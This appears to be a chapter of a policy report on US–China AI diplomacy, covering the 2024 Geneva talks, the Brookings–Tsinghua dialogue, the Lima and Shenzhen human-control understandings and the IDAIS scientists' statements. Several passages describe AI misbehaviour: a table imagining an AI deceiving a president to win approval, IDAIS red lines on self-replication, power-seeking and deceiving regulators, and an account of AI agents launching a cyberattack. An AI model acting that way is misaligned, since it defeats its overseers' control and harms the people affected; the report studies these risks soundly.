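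China's ambassador, Fu Cong, talked mostly about power between states. ABC News reported that he defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, warned against cliques that force others to take sides, and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He proposed open-source AI as the remedy. That could help a country that fears dependence on American companies, but it is hard to reconcile with a fear of losing control, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

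Two months earlier, in July 2026, China had launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in Shanghai the previous summer, when he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. His main argument was about access to AI rather than loss of control. But those countries would want access more if the AI reliably did what they asked, and Beijing would also want reliable AI because it would gain customers and influence by supplying it.

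## The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold them six months earlier, at a summit in Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley Declaration.

The White House and China's Foreign Ministry described the purpose of the talks differently from the start. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the AI talks alongside counternarcotics and other areas of dialogue and cooperation, and does not connect them with any risk. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls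 were stifling China's technological progress. The main dispute at Geneva was therefore apparent before the talks were scheduled.

The presidents also had not settled what the talks would consist of. Their foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, discussed the talks again in Beijing in April 2024 and agreed to hold them, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

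### Who went and what they planned to discuss

Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It included other officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, also lists the science and industry ministries, the state economic planners, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry.

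About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024).

A few days before the talks, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, especially advanced systems, and did not expect to reach any particular agreement, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that policies protecting American technology were "not up for negotiation". Of these policies, Beijing cared most about the export controls introduced in October 2022, which restrict sales to China of the best AI chips from American companies such as Nvidia.

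Some of the officials' reasons for talking had little to do with AI escaping control. One told reporters that intense competition called for intense diplomacy, to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict (NY1, *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Another told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Washington could more easily win other countries over to its approach to AI if they saw it engaging seriously with China.

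### Two readouts of one meeting

The American summary is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The table compares it with the Chinese one.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern to either side |
| Principles | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should be people-centred, beneficial, safe and fair |
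| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on China's AI |
| Global rules | Keep building a global consensus | The UN should play the leading role |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Neither government mentioned loss of control or misalignment. The nearest either came was "risk", which could mean almost anything.

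The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. A former international lawyer, commenting on the talks for Geopolitechs, took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) noted that American worries about misuse partly justified the export controls that China objected to. Both governments were in effect arguing about what China might do with powerful AI that worked as intended.

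Solving alignment would settle neither complaint. Washington would still worry about how Beijing used AI, and Beijing would still want the chips, probably more than before, because reliable AI would be more useful to its economy and its army. At the talks, the two sides committed only to keep in touch.

### What participants said later

Most of the evidence that anyone raised loss of control at Geneva comes from interviews two years later. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the American delegation's high hopes soon collapsed. They recalled that Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

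Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had worked with his Chinese counterpart to prepare for the talks. He told the newspaper that the Chinese were not as "AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that AI able to match people at any intellectual task was coming and would transform the world. He said they therefore found misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract" and less relevant to the ways China was using AI.

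This account is plausible, but it comes from one side. The newspaper did not give the four attendees' nationalities, though they seem to have known the American delegation's hopes firsthand. Those hopes are also hard to reconcile with what officials said publicly at the time. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024) described the officials who briefed the press as "at pains to lower expectations". The officials may have been more hopeful in private, or later accounts may have exaggerated the disappointment.

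Other American accounts are more favorable. Sullivan conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results, but wrote that both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. The Japan Times reported soon after the talks that officials from both countries stressed a shared desire to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. If that report is accurate, the Chinese officials did not dismiss every AI catastrophe, though such a war need not involve loss of control, since a computer following its instructions could start one by accident.

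Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, was more skeptical than Sullivan of China's apparent indifference. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and he doubted that Beijing was as ignorant of the risks, or as uninterested in human-level AI, as it claimed.

Chinese writers were more positive, at least in public. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted experts who saw a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's ways of governing AI. *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI* (Peng, 2024) called the talks a good beginning that demonstrated common interests. Neither piece was a first-hand account of the talks, and both are compatible with the American account, since Chinese officials could value a dialogue with Washington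 while regarding the Americans' preferred topic as a distraction.

### Disbelief, delegates or chips

Perhaps the Chinese officials did not believe that people could lose control of AI. The Geopolitechs commentator, who had spent months in expert discussions of AI governance, gave this some support by reporting that most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI, and thought that concrete research might still be needed to prove that existential risks were real.

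The same commentator defined existential risk as the use of AI to control or make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That definition mostly covers misuse, so the two delegations may have used "existential risk" to mean different dangers. "Loss of control" can also mean different dangers to different people.

Low urgency fits the evidence better than outright disbelief. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months before the talks. The Cyberspace Administration sent officials to Geneva, and its standards committee, TC260, warned companies about deceptive models the same year. Sullivan thought that Xi and Wang were convinced in principle that the two countries had to cooperate, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Low urgency would also have been reasonable for officials who thought that the most dangerous models would be American.

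A second explanation is that Beijing sent the wrong people. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, whereas the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Geopolitechs commentator pointed out that Yang's department handles relations with the United States, while the ministry's arms control department negotiates on global AI governance. The choice suggests that Beijing saw the meeting chiefly as US–China diplomacy.

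The Chinese delegation had authority over AI, but it may have lacked people who could discuss how to test a model for deception. It included the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the country's chatbots, and the ministries for science and industry. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments make the decisions. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing.

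Beijing chose its delegates, and it could have sent engineers if it had been eager for a technical discussion about losing control of AI. The makeup of the delegation is therefore better read as evidence of China's priorities than as a separate cause of the talks' failure.

Chips are the best documented of the three explanations. Xi complained about export controls at Woodside, Yang's delegation did the same at Geneva, and the Foreign Ministry included the complaint in its readout. Singer opposes a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, and notes that the idea was also rejected in 2024.

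China's objections to export controls did not by themselves make agreement impossible. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), held just after Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, Sullivan said that Chinese officials objected to the controls "at all levels", in public and in private. At the Lima meeting, Xi protested about the controls in his opening remarks and still agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

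The difference may lie in what China would have had to give up. The Lima agreement did not limit anyone's progress in AI, but a serious conversation about runaway AI leads fairly quickly to the question of whether developers should slow down or submit to tests. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits on a capability as "a trap". The export controls would have made that suspicion much more plausible, since the people warning about advanced AI were also trying to stop China from building it.

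Some Americans have since given Beijing further reason to suspect that such talks are a trap. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, argued in July 2026 for renewed talks partly because they would help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities in AI and perhaps exploit them. Chu does not appear to have attended the Geneva talks.

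### Why no second round followed

Beijing said it wanted more talks, so none of this explains why they stopped. After Sullivan visited Wang in August 2024, the Chinese government announced that a second round would take place "at an appropriate time", according to Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*. Sullivan also discussed AI safety and risk with Xi on that trip. The announcement gave no date for the second round, and the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without holding one.

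Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest, because its approach to AI was "far more laissez-faire". He has a motive to blame his successors, but others also describe little interest in talks. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. They saw AI as a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win.

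The channel lapsed for at least two reasons. The governments failed to arrange a second meeting in the eight months after the first, when a shared sense of urgency might have produced one. A new American administration then did not pursue the talks until the spring of 2026, when a powerful new model from Anthropic alarmed both governments and the presidents agreed to talk again.

Xiao wrote in August 2026 that the main obstacles to progress were political rather than technical, and advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Her advice would have helped at Geneva, where the delegates could hardly discuss the dangers of advanced AI without also discussing who was allowed to build it.

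The Geneva meeting is weak evidence that fear of losing control is the basis of official talks between the two countries. If the later accounts are right, the Americans pressed that fear and the Chinese set it aside, yet the meeting still took place and Beijing asked for another. China evidently had other reasons to attend, including its relationship with Washington and its desire for chips. Although the Americans were more worried in 2024, their government abandoned the channel a few months later, when new leaders ranked the dangers differently.

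Opinion in China may have moved the other way. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research institute, has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. If a Chinese delegation included researchers from the lab, it would be much harder to accuse China of treating the danger as theoretical.

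## Human control over nuclear and military decisions, from Lima to Shenzhen

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing research centre, began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, four and a half years before the American and Chinese governments met in Geneva. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds. The experts talked mostly about weapons that stay under the control of the people who deploy them, so their dialogue helps show whether rivals will discuss AI when misalignment is not the main worry.

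### Seven years of unofficial talks

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, explained its origins in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar with participants from both countries. He and his colleagues feared that the two governments would build up military AI without talking to each other, and that a misunderstanding could then lead to a war neither wanted. They also hoped that any norms the two leading powers accepted would spread to other countries.

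The leaders of the early rounds kept the talks confidential until December 2020, when they published an account, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). According to this account, the teams discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how to keep attacks proportionate and under human oversight, and what data armies should be allowed to train the weapons on. Both teams agreed that such weapons must comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The Chinese experts also proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated.

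Each team wrote memos for the other on how AI could fail. Meserole thought the memos were among the dialogue's most useful results. They made it harder for either side to believe that the other was ignoring the dangers, a belief that gives a government a reason to rush and neglect its own safeguards.

The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, took care not to reveal which country's weapon had caused an accident. In some games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She found that participants could discuss even AI and nuclear war in the games, which would have been difficult in an ordinary meeting.

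The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of glossaries, one by each team. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which has since grown, the American experts distinguish loss of control over an AI system from an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Such a crisis can begin with a technical failure that governments cannot quickly contain. It could also happen with every AI system working as instructed, if governments use AI in conditions where they can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict.

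The dialogue's later work on military crises covers misalignment only briefly. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* is a joint publication by members of both delegations. In it, Sisson lists seven general ways such a crisis could start, of which three are technical failures and four are government uses of AI. "Malicious AI" appears once, as an example of one kind of technical failure. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation and had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, also suggests in the publication that the two countries discuss loss of control over frontier models "in parallel".

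Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, told the Brookings webinar that players in the war games kept insisting on human control because they did not know how an AI "thinks". That worry is closer to a fear of misalignment than to a fear of an enemy's excellent weapons. The dialogue is therefore a good test of whether rivals will discuss AI that isn't trying to escape, but a weaker test of whether they will discuss AI they fully trust.

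The Chinese team published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) in June 2026, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks. Its five essays cover AI safety, the two countries' approaches to human-level AI, military AI and disinformation. Xiao Qian lists loss of control among the subjects that American and Chinese experts now discuss unofficially, but her main examples of shared danger are cyberattacks and biological weapons. She also warns that a government might mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for an attack.

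Two of her colleagues suggest ways to avoid such mistakes. Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a channel for checking whether a dangerous anomaly is real, spoofed or spreading, without trying to settle blame immediately. Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS wants the governments to give each other a few hours to verify AI-generated material, such as a fake video, before they respond politically. Both proposals would be useful even if alignment were solved, because people could still use an obedient AI to make fake videos.

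The dialogue survived a pandemic and two changes of American president. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, attributed this to mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and said both countries feared "sleepwalking" into a conflict. The fourteen rounds are good evidence that experts will keep talking about AI for that reason, but weaker evidence about governments, since the experts had no power to make commitments. Xiao acknowledged that new sanctions made the talks harder.

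### Whether the experts prepared the official agreement

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Kahl and Ryan Hass of Brookings had already written in the think tank's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that both teams of experts believed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. They added that the teams had worked discreetly, partly so that the two governments would gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

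Several people connected with the dialogue have claimed some credit for Lima. At the Brookings webinar, Kahl said he was proud that the presidents had "endorsed this principle", though he did not quite claim that the dialogue had persuaded them. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and attributed the progress on nuclear weapons to the glossary. Qi wrote that unofficial talks had made a "tangible policy impact" but gave no example.

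The experts had ways to reach officials. Tsinghua CISS does research for China's Foreign Ministry, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, chaired the centre when the dialogue began.

The White House also wanted to discuss limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense in 2023 (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*). Another expert thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to let AI control nuclear weapons. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, the two governments set up their own working group on nuclear command and control issues in 2024.

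The dialogue probably helped by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle, but the evidence does not show that Biden and Xi needed the dialogue to reach an agreement.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

The White House said Biden and Xi both saw a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Bangkok Post's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). It added that they stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. The two governments therefore avoided the kind of mismatch found in their accounts of Geneva.

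Chinese scholars sometimes describe the agreement as broader than its English text. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, in the June 2026 volume, refers to a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". The White House version covers only the decision to use them.

That difference matters because AI could shape a nuclear decision without making it. Suppose an AI early-warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack. A second system selects targets and recommends retaliation, and the president approves the plan within minutes. A human has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but nearly all the president's information came from machines. The statement does not cover early warning or targeting. Qi similarly writes that AI's role in strategy is not simply a matter of "controlling the button", because armies embed it at many points in large systems of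 people and machines.

Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and thinks some uses may be beneficial. He would rather have the two countries go through the system step by step and agree where the red lines are.

The Lima statement also sets no specific rule for conventional forces, whose weapons could start a crisis that leads to a nuclear decision. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, noted that nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, but that shipboard defence systems did not. If the automatic defences of a US and a Chinese warship fired on each other in the Taiwan Strait, neither government would have broken the Lima commitment.

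The leaders did not provide for verification either. A year later, Stokes (2025) was still recommending that the governments work out how to implement and verify what they had agreed. Verification would be hard. Kahl points out that an observer can seldom tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and that opening military systems to inspection could expose them to spies. Sun adds that officers may have little chance to intervene even in systems that supposedly keep a human in charge. An inspector who saw an officer at a console would not know whether the officer ever rejected the machine's advice.

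The agreement was easy to accept because neither side had to change what it was doing. Jake Sullivan told reporters that it did not arise from any fear that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called the agreement "a good place to start". It was the two countries' first such declaration, but it was not a formal agreement, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out.

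The agreement still took a year to reach. Reports before the Woodside summit in November 2023 had raised hopes of a joint statement on AI, but the leaders agreed only to hold talks. Those talks, held in Geneva, produced nothing on nuclear command. In July 2024 The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) found no sign that the two countries' positions were converging, but Biden and Xi agreed four months later. The agreement required little of either country, so the obstacle was probably their relationship rather than the idea itself.

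A promise that is easy to make can still be useful. If a general in either country later proposes automating the decision to launch, opponents can point out that the president has already ruled it out. Britain and France have issued similar statements, and Stokes suggested extending the agreement to other nuclear powers. Sun also wants to include Russia and, eventually, to apply the principle to other strategic weapons.

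### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi appear to have extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The main evidence is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's CNBC interview on November 20. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

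The first rule would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only a large attack. Later in the interview, Bessent said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, which suggests that he meant the narrower rule. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a commander who switched on a thousand drones in the morning and read their report that evening would have been involved in the operation.

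Voice of America reported in November that neither government's written statements after the talks contained this agreement. According to China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China's main AI standards committee, TC260, had used the same phrase in its 2025 framework. The phrase could cover weapons, but it could just as well refer to chatbots, and it sets no rule for military operations.

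The two governments might also disagree about what "autonomous" means. The American glossary from the Brookings dialogue defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can stop it. Beijing tends to count only weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off, according to Breaking Defense. Almost no army would want such a weapon, so if China applied its definition to the Shenzhen understanding, it could keep its promise without giving up anything it was likely to build.

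The United States might not have to give up much either. Qi notes that a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Experts had again been working on the same question. In September, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, had proposed steps on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The timing coincides, but there is even less evidence of influence here than there was for Lima.

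Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said American laboratories needed to stay ahead because they were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He evidently saw no contradiction between racing for better AI and agreeing to limit its use. There need not be one, because the Shenzhen understanding, as he described it, restricts what armies may let AI do on its own, but not how capable the AI may become.

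### Why people should make the decision

Governments have several reasons to keep people in charge of weapons, and most of them do not depend on misalignment.

| Danger | Example | Would it remain if alignment were solved? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system | An AI conceals evidence of a false alarm because it is pursuing an aim of its own | No |
| An error by an obedient system | An AI mistakes a routine incident for an attack | Largely |
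| An adversary's interference | An enemy corrupts the data that an AI learned from | Yes |
| Lost time for decision | Two automated forces react to each other faster than commanders can follow | Yes, and it might get worse |

Requiring a human decision is a poor defence against a misaligned AI that is good at deception. If the AI controls what the president sees, it can use false information to get approval that the president gives in good faith. The Lima commitment would stop a rogue system only if the system needed human approval and could not trick anyone into giving it. Solving alignment would remove this danger.

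Human judgment has a better record against honest mistakes. CNAS wrote that during the Cold War, people narrowly kept some of the most dangerous malfunctions of nuclear warning systems from ending in disaster. AI systems may also misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). Solving alignment might reduce such errors somewhat, since a system that reliably did what its operator intended would presumably indicate when its answer was uncertain. But it would still depend on its sensors, and a person who doubted a confident but wrong answer might prevent a war.

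Even if every AI obeyed its operator, an enemy could exploit that obedience. Fu worried that one country might contaminate another's training data, causing a reconnaissance system to give commanders false information. An enemy could also forge an order. A human in charge might notice that something was wrong, although people fall for forgeries too. Kahl proposed supplementing the Lima statement with a promise by each country not to disrupt the other's nuclear command systems with AI. That promise would matter just as much if every AI were obedient, because an enemy could order its own AI to disrupt those systems.

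Having too little time to decide is the danger that depends least on the AI going wrong. CNAS (2021) warned that even properly functioning AI could speed up combat until people could no longer keep up and had to hand control to machines. Some Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Qi lists shorter decision times first among the risks of military AI.

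This is also where an agreement between rivals helps most. A government can protect itself against some of its own AI's mistakes by keeping a person in charge, whatever the other side does. But human decisions take time, and an army that waits for them may lose to one that does not. Each government will accept that delay more easily if it believes the other has accepted it too.

Solving alignment would make it harder to justify the delay that human control adds to military decisions. A general who wants to automate a decision now has to answer the objection that the AI might misbehave. If the AI reliably did what its operators intended, the officer at the console might look like the slowest and least dependable part of the system. Both governments would then have more reason to want a binding rule on human control, but also more reason to break it.

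## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Brookings–Tsinghua experts talked mostly about weapons that stay under the control of the people who deploy them. In October 2023 a different group of Chinese and Western experts, many of them computer scientists, began meeting to discuss AI that humans might be unable to control. They call their meetings the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and had held five by April 2026, each ending with a joint statement advising governments and AI developers.

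### Who meets and who pays

Four professors convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, joined them at the second meeting.

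The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Its known funders are American foundations. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. Chinese research institutes co-hosted the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, and may have paid some of the costs.

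Several Chinese signatories are close to their government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue Lan of Tsinghua as an important adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee on AI governance, and Xi Jinping has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who took part in the Brookings dialogue, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also include two employees of CAICT, the state think tank, who signed in Shanghai. No serving American official appears on the lists for the first four meetings.

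People from AI companies have signed too. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. So did Saad Siddiqui, who works for the Safe AI Forum and led the comparison of 44 American and Chinese policy documents.

Some of the Chinese participants had already endorsed Western warnings about AI. Zeng signed both the March 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that May, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2024 Yao and Xue were among Bengio's co-authors on an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

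### From Ditchley to Beijing

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the dialogue's statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The 19 signatories warned that terrorists might soon use AI to develop weapons, and saw a "serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether".

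They asked governments to register models above a certain level of ability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. If a system crossed certain red lines, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories did not decide what the red lines should be or specify whose "appropriate norms and values" AI should follow.

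Participants agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024, intending to build on the list at later meetings. The table paraphrases the red lines from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and shows the main danger behind each.

| Red line | What the signatories would rule out | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An AI that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Misalignment |
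| Power-seeking | An AI that acts to increase its power and influence unduly | Misalignment |
| Assisting weapon development | An AI that substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Misuse |
| Cyberattacks | An AI that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously | Misuse, but also misalignment |
| Deception | An AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | Misalignment |

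The red line on deception protects the other four, because if a model can hide its abilities from its examiners, its test results reveal little about whether it would copy itself or help build a weapon.

The first line is narrower than it looks, because it permits self-improvement that people approve. A company could let its best model design a better one, which then designs a better one still, with an executive approving each step without understanding it. This would not clearly cross the line, but it is close to the "intelligence explosion" that the Peking University scientists feared.

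The cyberattack line is only partly about misuse. A criminal could order an attack, but an AI could also start one by itself, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face in July 2026. The signatories also defined this line by what a system is able to do, regardless of who gives the orders. By that standard, some models had probably crossed it, or come close, by the spring of 2026.

To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross them. They also proposed that countries open their markets only to sellers whose home country had passed an international audit showing that its rules met global standards. This was much more demanding than registration, because a government that failed the audit could lose export markets for its AI companies.

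### Emergency plans and verification

In Venice that September, the scientists turned to how governments might enforce the lines. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the danger "could arrive at any time". It also asked states to cooperate on safety, separately from their competition over AI's capabilities.

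Their first proposal was for emergency agreements. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to serious AI incidents, and the authorities would work together on a global contingency plan. They would also agree on tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger a response.

Their second proposal was that developers should submit a "safety case" before releasing a model above a set threshold. A safety case is a detailed argument that a system is safe, like the ones engineers in other dangerous industries already have to make. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.

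The third proposal, which matters most for rivals, was to research ways for states to verify developers' safety claims and, eventually, one another's. The methods might include outside audits, tamper-resistant records or mechanisms built into AI chips. A government could then check, for instance, whether a rival had declared a large training run. Dong later made a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calling for Chinese, American and other scientists to work together on independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets.

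The demands had become much more specific since Ditchley, where the scientists asked for an international "coordination process" without describing it. But some had become weaker. At Ditchley and Beijing the signatories wanted a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, while in Venice they asked for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research.

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, focused most on misalignment. Its signatories wrote that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", whereas earlier statements had treated loss of control largely as a future risk. They called for safety evaluations before and after release, red lines that countries could verify with the help of an international body, and research on systems that are safe by design.

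Nine months later, in their London statement of April 2026, the scientists turned almost entirely to misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that criminals and terrorists with very limited resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and thought biological misuse was "not far behind". They mentioned loss of control only near the end, among the later dangers for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

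Their recommendations were also more immediate. The signatories called on governments to protect power grids and hospitals and to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They asked developers, with government support, to give trusted defenders early access to new models. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for hacking ability above which a model must be tested and its release may be delayed. They wanted this in a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

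The London statement gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, but it does not mention the Beijing red lines. The subject probably changed because models had improved so quickly at hacking, not because concern about misalignment had fallen. The change also made agreement easier, because neither government wants a terrorist to be able to shut down its hospitals.

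### Traces in official texts

Zhang made the boldest claim for the dialogues' influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when writing their policies. But he helped found the dialogues, and he gave no example.

Several official texts resemble the scientists' statements. Two months after the Beijing dialogue, ministers in Seoul described AI that deceives people or copies itself without permission. Their declaration, which China did not join, is the closest match in a multilateral text. In 2025 China's standards committee, TC260, wrote of AI that might copy itself and acquire outside resources. A Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, included emergency response, shared information about threats,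 and mutual recognition of safety tests, all of which resemble proposals from the Venice dialogue. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation whose head signed the Shanghai statement, cautions in its *Special Edition* that the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, and that nobody had been publicly assigned to carry it out.

Other phrases are older than the dialogues. Ethical norms published by China's science ministry in 2021 included the rule that Chinese officials repeated after the Shenzhen summit, that AI should always be under human control. Xue chaired the body that produced the norms. The influence may therefore have run partly in the other direction, with Chinese experts bringing established official language to the dialogues.

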